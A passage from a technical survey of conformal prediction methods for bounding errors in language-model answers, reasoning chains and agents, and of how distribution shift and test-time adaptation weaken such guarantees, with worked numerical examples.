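5. Delete every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above this threshold, and have a language model join the rest into a text.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, α is 20%, and ten calibration answers have these thresholds, in order:

0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.66, 0.71, 0.90

The answer with a threshold of 0 has no false claims. Since 0.8 × 11 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, k is 9 and the threshold for new answers is 0.71. A new answer about Abraham Lincoln makes four claims: he was the 16th president (0.96), he led the country through the Civil War (0.92), he worked as a postmaster (0.64), and he was born in Idaho (0.35). The method keeps the first two. It deletes the false claim about his birthplace, but also the true claim that he worked as a postmaster.

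With a limit of 5%, k would be 11. Ten calibration answers provide only ten thresholds, so the operator would have to delete everything.

### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration answers and the new one are exchangeable, the probability that all the claims left in the new answer are true is at least 1 − α. In the example, the usual ranking argument gives a probability of at least 9/11, or about 82%. The guarantee also requires that the joining step add no claims.

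The probability applies to whole answers, so one false claim among thirty counts as a failure. Like other split conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average, not for a particular answer or topic. It also does not ensure that the answer is complete.

With a small calibration set, the error rate on future answers is more likely to be far from the average. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers for each of three tasks and calibrated on 25 at a time. With 25 independent calibration answers and a 20% error limit, the Beta distribution for coverage gives a 9% chance that more than 30% of future answers will contain an error.

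### Limiting other kinds of error

An operator may care more about the number of false claims than about whether there are any. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has a maximum and never increases as the threshold tightens. Let λ be the threshold, R(λ) the average loss on the n calibration answers, and B the largest possible loss. The operator uses the smallest λ for which

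[n / (n + 1)] × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new answer is then at most α.

Suppose the loss is the number of false claims left in an answer, capped at five, and the operator will accept an average loss of 0.5 per answer. There are 99 calibration answers.

| Threshold | Total loss on calibration answers | Left side of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | (71 + 5) / 100 = 0.76 |
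| 0.6 | 52 | (52 + 5) / 100 = 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 38 | (38 + 5) / 100 = 0.43 |

Of these three thresholds, only 0.7 meets the limit. The added 5 is the largest loss the new answer could have. Even with that loss, the average over all 100 answers is below 0.5, and under exchangeability the new answer is equally likely to be any of them.

The formula doesn't push the average loss far below the limit. In one test, a network outlined polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

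If the loss is 1 for an answer with any false claim and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the same threshold as conformal factuality. The guarantee doesn't cover the share of remaining claims that are false, which many operators would want to limit, because that share can rise as the threshold tightens. If one of four claims is false and the method deletes a true one, the share rises from 25% to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise in this way, the guarantee can fail by almost any amount.

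They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any tighter one. This restores the guarantee but can be very strict. If the highest-scoring claim in an answer is false, some threshold leaves only that claim, so the replacement makes the answer's loss 1 at every threshold that keeps it. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) instead tests every candidate threshold and corrects for the number of tests. With 400 calibration images and up to 20,000 thresholds, the correction loosens a 10% limit on false claims in image descriptions to 17%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves more generally that the guarantee holds whenever the procedure is stable, meaning roughly that one more example hardly changes the result.

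### How much content is lost

Mohri and Hashimoto's results with GPT-4 show that the cost depends on the task:

| Task | Answers without errors, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | About 25% | About 80% | About half |
| Questions from Google searches | About 78% | About 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

The loss was much larger when Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. At a 10% error limit, the same scoring method kept only 24% of the claims. Filtering removes true claims along with false ones because actual scores are only weakly related to the truth. Cherian and colleagues raised the share kept to 39% by training a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as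 possible.

Operators can improve the scores without using a larger model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, for models that answer from reference documents, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Without reference documents, the operator can ask the model that wrote the answer whether each claim is true and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score. For image descriptions, Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that this method separated true claims from false ones better than an external checking model did.

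### Guarantees for kinds of question

An average error rate can hide large differences between topics. If 90% of questions are about famous people and 10% about obscure ones, error rates of 6% and 46% average to 10%. Cherian and colleagues found a similar problem in biographies of 8,516 people from Wikipedia. When they used one threshold for everyone, the error rate was higher for people whose pages were viewed less often.

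One method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question. If these features sort questions into groups that don't overlap, this amounts to calibrating each group separately. For overlapping groups, such as those defined by medical topic and by source of the question, the method fits the threshold by quantile regression. With α = 0.1, the regression penalises a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the fitted threshold lies above about 90% of the correct thresholds for the calibration answers. The fit also includes the new answer. Because its correct threshold is unknown, the method tries possible values for it.

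The error limit then holds in every group the operator has specified. In the biographies, the method did this by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. A useful guarantee for every individual question is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

Cherian and colleagues also let the error limit vary, so that most answers keep at least 70% of their claims. GPT-3.5's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine lost nearly all its claims when the required probability of being free of errors was 90%, but kept almost all of them at 63%. These probabilities are calibrated, which means that between 70% and 80% of the answers labelled 70% to 80% are free of errors. On the medical questions, the probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. Labelling answers this way is more honest than leaving them unlabelled, but many patients would not accept a 37%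 chance of an error in medical advice, and the label is useful only if the reader sees it.

For biographies, the available scores were so weak that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026), which also calibrates by group, acknowledges that a filter may meet its target but keep too few claims to be useful.

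### Reasoning chains

Deleting single claims works badly on a mathematical argument because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) points out that in the standard proof that √2 is irrational, "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". If the filter deletes the equation, "p² is even" has no support, even though it is true.

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims in an answer depend on which others. Their method keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on, and it calibrates the threshold on these sets of connected claims. On mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered answers were correct and properly supported, and the filtered answers retained close to 80% of the original claims.

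The filtered answers were also better starting points for a second attempt. GPT models at first made errors on 28% of the problems. When asked to complete answers filtered at a 5% error limit, they made errors on 10% if the filter had followed the graph and 26% if it had not.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. Rubin-Toles and colleagues reply that the error limit holds even with a poor dependency graph, although the filter may then delete more than necessary. This is right only if people judge the filtered arguments directly. To save work, the researchers instead calibrated on labels produced by assuming the graph was correct, so a wrong graph can make those labels wrong. They also found that GPT-4o struggled to produce graphs for long answers.

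A simpler method for long chains keeps everything up to the first doubtful step. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) give each step a risk score and cut the chain at the first score above a threshold. They choose the loosest threshold for which

(1 + number of calibration chains with an error in the kept part) / (n + 1) ≤ α

In one example, a boy has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model got the first two steps right but then computed the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, leaving out the 8 lost cards. That step's score was 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method kept only the first two steps. Another model continued from there and reached the right answer.

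At a 5% limit, the method kept 97.2% of the steps in arithmetic problems and 81.6% in school word problems. Accepting or rejecting whole chains kept 95.8% and 77.9%, though the difference on word problems is within the margin of error. Giving the kept steps to another model produced more correct answers than the best alternative in five of eight comparisons, by up to 5.5 percentage points. In the other three it did about one point worse. When the kept part of a wrong chain included an error, models did 20 points worse than with only the question. Such errors tended to be more common in the longest chains, because the 5% limit is again only an average.

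### Agents

Agents are harder still because they carry out a task over many steps, and a limit on errors at each step doesn't guarantee the same limit for the whole run. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error could be anything from 5% to 100%. Dividing the limit by the number of steps always keeps the whole run within it, but a 5% limit then becomes 0.25% at each step, which requires at least 399 calibration examples per step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that this correction is too strict when errors tend to occur together, as they do when steps share inputs and a model.

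Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division. Cheung and colleagues do this for finished reasoning chains, whose steps may depend on each other in any way. But an agent acts as it goes, so blocking one step changes the situations it meets later. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that standard conformal methods don't directly cover such runs. The calibration runs would have to use the same blocking rule, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

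### Correct answers that say too little

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. A program that deleted 90% of answers at random and kept the rest unchanged would therefore satisfy a 10% error limit. Mohri and Hashimoto say their filter rarely does this. At a 20% limit, it removed about half the claims from most biographies, but it reduced one about a Colombian high jumper to a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine.

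Counting only the answers actually given makes the limit more meaningful. Suppose a model gets 24 of 100 answers wrong. If blanks count as correct, withholding 14 of the wrong ones meets a 10% limit, but 10 of the remaining 86 answers are wrong, or 11.6%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies the limit to the answers given and proves that any method must withhold at least

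(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, where μ is the original error rate. For this model the minimum is 15.6%, however well the score ranks the answers. For questions from Google searches, on which five models had an average error rate of 80%, it is 78%. Deleting single claims can do better than this minimum when it turns a wrong answer into a correct one.

Chen and colleagues propose measuring usefulness directly. They take the answers that contained enough correct information before filtering and count how many still do afterwards. They also report the share of answers that aren't empty. Both measures are necessary alongside the error rate. In their tests, filtered answers were often of little use when the error limit was strict.

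An answer can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose a model writes that a drug relieves headaches and that people on blood thinners should avoid it. If the warning scores below the threshold, the filter deletes it and leaves a true but dangerous answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's results include a milder case, in which the filter removed the mention of polio from a biography that says an athlete pursued sport "despite his condition".

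A dependency graph could link a warning to the advice it qualifies, so that the filter keeps or deletes both. But Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that language models produced nonsensical graphs for biographies, so this may not work for ordinary prose. Conformal risk control can't limit omissions with the same threshold it uses to limit errors, because omissions increase as that threshold tightens. The operator can at least tell the reader that the filter has removed something.

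### Errors in the calibration labels

The guarantee assumes that the calibration labels are correct. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier labels by crowd workers that they checked the claims themselves. Larger studies often use language models instead. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge its own medical claims against reference answers, many of which a language model had also written. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues had a person review 372 claims labelled by GPT-5.4, the reviewer agreed with 86% of the labels.

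Random labelling errors mostly make the filter too strict. High-scoring claims are usually true, so a random error in their labels usually marks a true claim as false, which raises the threshold. *SCOPE* (2026) tested this on models that judge which of two answers is better. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped, the error rate stayed below the 10% limit, but in many cases the method accepted almost no judgements.

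Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a labelling model that makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers will mark confident false claims as true. Suppose it does this to every false claim in the three calibration answers with the highest thresholds above (0.66, 0.71 and 0.90). Their thresholds become 0, and the ninth smallest threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.55. At that threshold, four of the ten calibration answers still contain a false claim, but the operator believes that only one does. More labels from the same model would not reveal the problem, so people need to check a sample of the claims, especially the high-scoring ones.

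## Changed conditions and rare but correct cases

A bound learned from correct labels can still mislead an operator, because conditions may have changed since the operator collected the data or because an unusual output may be right.

### How a shift weakens a bound

Suppose heart rates in a hospital's old records follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 12.9 beats per minute. The interval from 40 to 100 then contains 98% of them. If the hospital starts using the model on a ward with sicker patients, whose heart rates have the same spread but a higher mean, coverage falls:

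| Mean heart rate on the new ward | Coverage | Correct values above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| 80 | 93.9% | 6.0% |
| 90 | 78.1% | 21.9% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With a mean of 90, even a perfect model would break the rule for more than one patient in five, and clipping would make each of those predictions wrong. A wider spread also lowers coverage, to 87.9% if the mean stays at 70 but the standard deviation grows by half. A narrower spread raises coverage, but the bounds then miss more errors. Such shifts probably explain part of the rise in SQRL's violations between KITTI and Cityscapes.

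### Limits on the loss

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on the loss of coverage based on how far the data depart from exchangeability, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

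In the simplest case, all the calibration data come from one distribution and all the new cases from another. Coverage then can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, including landing inside the bounds. When the mean heart rate moves from 70 to 80, the distance is 0.30, so coverage can fall by at most 30 percentage points, though it actually falls by only four.

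The theorem also covers data that change while the operator is collecting them:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the operator gives to calibration example i, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes if that example and the new case swap places. For exchangeable data every dᵢ is zero, so the weights don't reduce coverage. The result also holds if dᵢ measures the change in the distribution of the calibration scores instead of the full data. For example, a bound on the shape of cars keeps its coverage in the rain if rain doesn't change the distribution of those scores.

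An operator who expects gradual change can give recent examples more weight, for instance 0.99 to the latest, 0.99² to the one before, and so on. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each case, the theorem allows a loss of about 10 points with 1,000 equally weighted independent examples, but at most 2 with these weights. Reducing the weights faster would lower the possible loss further but leave too little data. If each weight were 0.95 times the next, the new case, whose weight is always 1, would have about 5% of the total weight. That is more than the 2% of misses allowed, so the interval would have to be infinite.

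Barber and colleagues tested the weights on electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, aiming for intervals that covered 90% of the values. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%. Weighting raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When the researchers shuffled the records, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, which confirms that change over time had caused the shortfall.

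An operator can't calculate the theorem's limit without knowing the new distribution. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for new cases that are nothing like the old ones.

### Reweighting for a known change in inputs

If the operator knows how the inputs have changed, the weights can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration example by

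w(x) = how common input x is now / how common it was in the old data

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration patients were adults and 100 were children, and half the patients at a new hospital are children. Each adult gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each child gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The operator then computes the bounds from the weighted data.

This method requires the ratio w(x). An operator can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, which is easy for two age groups but hard for photographs. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed. If the new hospital treats sicker children, their heart rates may be higher than those of the children in the old data, and the weights won't correct for this. Finally, the old data must include every kind of input that the model now receives, because weighting can't make up for missing kinds.

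Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size, which Tibshirani and colleagues estimate as (Σw)² / Σw². For the 1,000 patients, it is about 360. If the highest heart rates all belong to children, two children make up the top 1% of the weight, so the upper bound depends almost entirely on them.

In a test on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, Tibshirani and colleagues resampled the data to create a shift. Coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting restored it to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift, but an operator would have to estimate them.

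### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, require no knowledge of the shift. Their method checks whether each true answer fell inside its interval and adjusts the next interval:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target share of misses is α, and αₜ is the share the method uses to set the interval for case t. The error errₜ is 1 if the true answer fell outside and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005. With a target of 2%, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.49 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.01 points:

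| Case | αₜ | Share the interval aims to cover | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 98.00% | Inside |
| 2 | 2.01% | 97.99% | Outside |
| 3 | 1.52% | 98.48% | Outside |
| 4 | 1.03% | 98.97% | Inside |
| 5 | 1.04% | 98.96% | |

It takes 49 hits to offset one miss, so αₜ is stable when one case in 50 is a miss.

If αₜ starts at 2%, five misses in a row push it below zero. The interval then becomes infinite, so the next case can't be a miss and αₜ rises. An αₜ above 1 makes the interval empty, so the next case must be a miss and αₜ falls. This keeps αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ, which proves the guarantee. The total change in αₜ is γ times the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number, so that difference can't exceed (0.98 + 0.005)/0.005, or 197. Over 10,000 cases, the method will miss between 3 and 397 true answers, however the data change.

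This guarantee holds only in the long run, and infinite intervals help to meet it. When an interval is infinite, an operator has no bounds to enforce. After the five misses, the method would take about 45 cases to set a finite interval again.

### When the true answers arrive late or never

Adaptive conformal inference can't run without true answers, and a delay in receiving them weakens its guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of 30 cases amounts to running 30 copies of the method, each learning from every thirtieth case. The limit on excess misses then grows from 197 to about 5,900, which is too loose to be useful over 10,000 cases.

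The practical effect may be smaller, because an old answer is still informative if conditions change slowly. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio of the delay to the time over which errors stay correlated predicted performance well when the errors themselves drifted, but less well when their spread changed.

Delay can also make the method overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that a system may issue several predictions before the effect of an update is visible. If 100 predictions produce ten misses before the first label arrives, the method will lower αₜ ten times, although one or two steps might have been enough. In an experiment with consumer complaints, whose labels arrive on different days, the paper scales each update so that one day's complaints add up to one full step.

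The reason labels arrive late also matters. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves, for a related method of monitoring errors, that late labels preserve the guarantee if the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Loans don't meet this condition, because a borrower may default within months, but the bank learns that a loan was fully repaid only at the end of its term. The first labels to arrive are therefore mostly defaults.

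If correct labels never arrive on their own, the operator can pay experts for some. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that must either answer a case itself or send it to an expert for the correct label. Out of T cases, their method sends a random fraction T^(−1/3) to the expert, which is 10% of 1,000 cases but only 1% of a million. The possible shortfall in coverage shrinks at the same rate. The cases must be chosen at random because labels for only the suspicious ones would give a distorted picture of the rest. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a cleverer way of choosing cases can't improve the worst-case guarantee.

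### Learning from the model's own outputs

An operator without true answers can't use the model's corrected outputs to check the bounds, because those outputs always fall within them. If the operator clips heart rates to between 40 and 100 and later relearns the bounds from the clipped values, the upper bound can never rise, even if half the patients now have rates above 100.

Other versions tighten the bounds. If the operator deletes violations instead of clipping them, and the outputs are distributed like the original data, each round of relearning removes another 2%. After ten rounds, the bounds contain only 82% of the original distribution. Adaptive conformal inference would also tighten them. A clipped output is always inside its interval, so the method would never record a miss, and αₜ would rise by 0.01 percentage points with every case. After 800 cases, a 98% interval would have become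 a 90% interval.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, measured the problem in image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. They calibrated the sets on new images, treating the classifier's top label as the correct answer. The top label always fits the classifier's scores best, so the threshold is very tight. The sets then contain one label or none, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. On small photographs with strong added noise, coverage was 29% against a target of 80%. Calibrating with true labels raised coverage to 80%, but the sets then contained about five of the ten possible labels.

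They improved on this by replacing the classifier's label with a random one whenever it was unsure, which loosens the threshold. Coverage rose to 78% on the same photographs, but was only 53% on handwritten digits with strong noise. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the scores by the model's uncertainty on the new inputs, and reports results close to those of methods that use labels. In Siahkali and colleagues' test on the noisy photographs, however, this method's coverage was only 39%.

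An operator can also use uncertainty to raise an alarm instead of changing the bounds. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that adapt during use. Its limit on false alarms assumes that correct but uncertain predictions don't become much more common than in the old data, unless confident errors also increase. Checking this assumption also requires labels.

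### Groups hidden by the average

Even if nothing has changed, coverage can be 98% overall but much lower in a small group. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition that raises their heart rate, and the bounds cover 70% of them and 99.5% of everyone else. Total coverage is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 99.5%, which is still 98%. Among 10,000 patients, about 198 have correct values outside the bounds, which enforcement could damage. About three quarters of those patients (150) have the condition.

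Ideally, the bounds would have 98% coverage for each patient. Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) why this is impossible without assumptions about the data. Suppose one patient in a million has a heart rate that is always 300. A sample of 1,000 patients would almost certainly look the same whether or not such patients exist. A method that guarantees 98% coverage for every patient in any possible population must therefore allow for a rate of 300, and by the same argument for any other rate. The formal result, which they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, is that if the patients' features vary continuously, the intervals must have infinite expected length for almost every patient.

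A more modest aim is 98% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 5% of patients. Bounds that cover 99.9% of all patients achieve this, because if more than 2% of such a group fell outside them, that group alone would put more than 0.1% of all patients outside. But if heart rates are normally distributed, the interval would have to widen from 40–100 to about 28–112, and it would catch fewer errors. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if it has to guarantee this coverage for every possible group of that size.

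### Bounds for named groups

The operator can get tighter bounds by naming the groups in advance. For groups that don't overlap, *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) describes Vovk's solution of calibrating each group separately. In the example, this would widen the bounds for patients with the condition and tighten them for everyone else, whose 99.5% coverage is higher than necessary.

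Setting bounds for a small group requires a large overall sample. A two-sided 98% bound requires at least 99 values from each group, so if a group makes up 5% of patients, the sample must include about 2,000 patients. The stronger guarantee requires 236 values per group, or about 4,700 patients. For a condition that affects one patient in a thousand, the samples grow to about 99,000 and 236,000.

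Patients can also belong to several groups, such as people over 80 and people on a drug that slows the heart. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, fit one threshold that depends on all the groups, the approach that Cherian and colleagues later used for language models. Average coverage in each group is then at least the target, and exceeds it by at most

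number of groups / [(n + 1) × the group's share of the population]

With ten groups and 1,000 patients, coverage in a group that makes up 5% of patients could exceed the target by up to 20 points, so the formula doesn't rule out bounds that never reject anything. With 20,000 patients, the excess is at most one point. A randomised version of the method removes the excess.

These guarantees average over possible calibration samples. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a guarantee for the actual sample used, but its margin of error is inversely proportional to the group's share and, roughly, to the square root of the sample size. With ten groups and 20,000 patients, the basic version's margin is too wide to guarantee anything about a group that makes up 5% of patients.

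### Real extremes

Some correct extremes, such as a record storm, don't belong to any group that an operator could name in advance. Records are more common than they seem. If old and new values are exchangeable, the chance that the next m values include one higher than all n before them is m / (n + m). In the French rainfall data that Ear and colleagues used as observations, some places had only 126 rainy summer days in 25 years. The next 11 years would add about 55, so the chance of a new record is 55/181, or 30%, even in a stable climate. Empirical quantile mapping would lower a correct forecast of that record to the old maximum, unless the operator fits a curve that extends beyond that maximum, as Ear and colleagues did.

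Gibbs and Candès used historical share prices to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals were based on forecast errors over the previous 1,250 trading days, or about five years, so they adapted slowly to new data. During the 2008 financial crisis, they failed to cover the actual volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. A bank that clipped its forecasts to such intervals could have discarded correct warnings when it most needed them.

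When Gibbs and Candès added their adaptive update to an unchanged forecasting model, coverage averaged over two-year windows stayed near 90% for all 12 stocks. For the four stocks they show in detail, the intervals had clearly failed without the update, so the usual improvement is probably smaller. The update widens the interval only after a miss, so it can't protect a correct forecast on the first day of a crisis.

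Clipping a forecast that exceeds the historical record does the most damage when the model is exactly right. If the record is 120 mm of rain and the model correctly predicts 150 mm, clipping to the record adds a 30 mm error on the day when the forecast matters most. An operator who stores only the clipped value also loses the evidence that the model was right. An operator who keeps the original prediction as well can compare both with the true value once it is known, and raise a bound that has rejected real extremes.

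## Unstable updates, manipulated inputs and the decision to intervene

Enforcement can make outputs worse even when the bounds are right. Methods that update the model during use carry most of this risk, because each update changes how the model processes every later input.

### How updates collapse

Tent makes a classifier more confident, but a classifier can be perfectly confident while giving the same answer to every input. Suppose a model gives three pictures a 73%, 73% and 27% chance of showing a cat, and the third shows a dog. Suppose also that Tent can adjust only one parameter, a number added to every picture's "cat" score.

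| Shift | Probability of "cat" | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73%, 73%, 27% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 88%, 88%, 50% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 98%, 98%, 88% | 0.18 |

The model leans towards "cat" on two of the three pictures, so a larger shift lowers the average entropy. Once the shift passes 1, the model labels the dog in the third picture a cat, and a larger shift then lowers that picture's entropy too. A real network has many parameters, and some can raise confidence without favouring a class. Errors can still build up over many batches, though, until the model predicts only a few classes, which researchers call collapse.

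*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), an early benchmark of ten methods, found that settings such as the learning rate are very hard to choose because an update on one batch affects the predictions for later ones. When Schirmer and colleagues deliberately set Tent's learning rate too high on mildly noisy photographs, the model gave every image the same label after a few updates. According to *BoTTA* (2025), the 2023 benchmark also found that the methods depend heavily on the original model and are not very robust.

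Newer methods collapse too. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested them on long streams of photographs in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. The accuracy of a standard network, in per cent, was:

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| EATA (2022) | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
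| CMF (2024) | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
| ROID (2024) | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| PALM (2025) | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The hard stream exaggerates the problem for this network, which was already nearly useless there. A vision transformer gives clearer evidence. CMF raised the transformer's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.5% on the easy stream but lowered it from 14.8% to 1.8% on the hard stream.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found no sign of collapse over 256 batches of heavily corrupted images, even though the model was never reset. That stream was far shorter than the ones Lim and colleagues used, and it had ten classes instead of a thousand. The study did find milder harm. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points over 75 combinations of corruption and severity, but each of the three methods tested did worse than the original model in six or seven of them.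 These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

### Batches dominated by one class

Recalculating normalisation statistics does not learn from the model's own predictions, but it can fail on a single batch. Suppose an activation that responds to wheels is 8 for cars and 2 for everything else. If half the training images show cars, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the layer normalises the activation to +1 for cars and −1 for other objects.

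Suppose a batch contains only cars, half with an activation of 7.5 and half with 8.5. The batch has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Normalising with these statistics turns 8.5 into +1 and 7.5 into −1, the value that used to mean "no wheels". The layer removes what the cars have in common and magnifies a trivial difference between them.

A larger batch doesn't help if it also contains only cars. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, point out that when many inputs of one class arrive in a row, the statistics reflect the class rather than the change in conditions. Such runs are common in practice. For example, a camera in a car park records mostly cars.

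Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, measured the effect on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They took a network trained on the photographs, recalculated its statistics for each batch, and averaged its predictions for each image and its mirror image. This worked well when the classes were mixed, but when images arrived sorted by class, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged network.

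Sorting inputs by class can also disturb parameter updates. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, where images arrived one at a time, sorting lowered EATA's average accuracy from 38.2% to 30.8% but hardly affected Tent. Tent did poorly even with mixed classes, classifying only 1.5% of foggy images correctly. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) also warns that models that match images with text may collapse when the proportions of classes change sharply.

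An operator can reduce the risk by counting the original model's predicted labels before recalculating any statistics. If most of the batch seems to belong to one class, keeping the training statistics is safer.

### Satisfying rules by reporting less

A model that adapts to learned rules can also reduce its violations without making fewer errors. Take a detector looking at a set of street scenes with 120 cars. Suppose each correct box breaks 0.72 rules on average, as it would under SQRL's 36 rules per class, and each wrong box breaks five. The table compares the detector before adaptation with two possible results:

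| Detector | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes | Missed cars | Total errors | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 158 |
| Reports only the most typical cars | 38 | 2 | 82 | 84 | 37 |
| Reports nothing | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The second detector has 77% fewer violations but 40% more errors. A missed car has no box, so it can't violate a rule about boxes. A detector that reports nothing would therefore have the lowest rule loss, even though it would be dangerous to use in a vehicle.

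SQRL did not have this effect in the rain, since the detector's precision score rose along with its compliance, but Naik and colleagues needed labels to measure precision. An operator without labels can at least compare the number of boxes before and after adaptation. A learned minimum for the number of cars per batch would also help, except when the road is empty.

The same problem affects any quantity that a method optimises. Tent reduces uncertainty by design, so lower uncertainty after running Tent is no evidence that the predictions have improved. The operator needs to check them with a measure that the method doesn't optimise.

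### What a late correction is worth

Most benchmarks wait for a method to finish with one batch before supplying the next. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, instead measured what adaptation is worth when time is limited. In their strictest test, batches of 64 corrupted photographs arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, about as fast as the unadapted network could process them. If a method was still busy, it missed batches, and every missed prediction counted as wrong:

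| Method | Accuracy without a deadline | Batches processed | Accuracy on those batches | Accuracy over all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Recalculated statistics | 31.7% | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 42.9% | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 48.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 49.1% | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

CMF was the most accurate method without a deadline but the least accurate in this table with one. With the deadline, it processes only a quarter of the batches, so it can't rank first however good its predictions are. When batches arrived four times more slowly, the ranking was almost the same as without a deadline.

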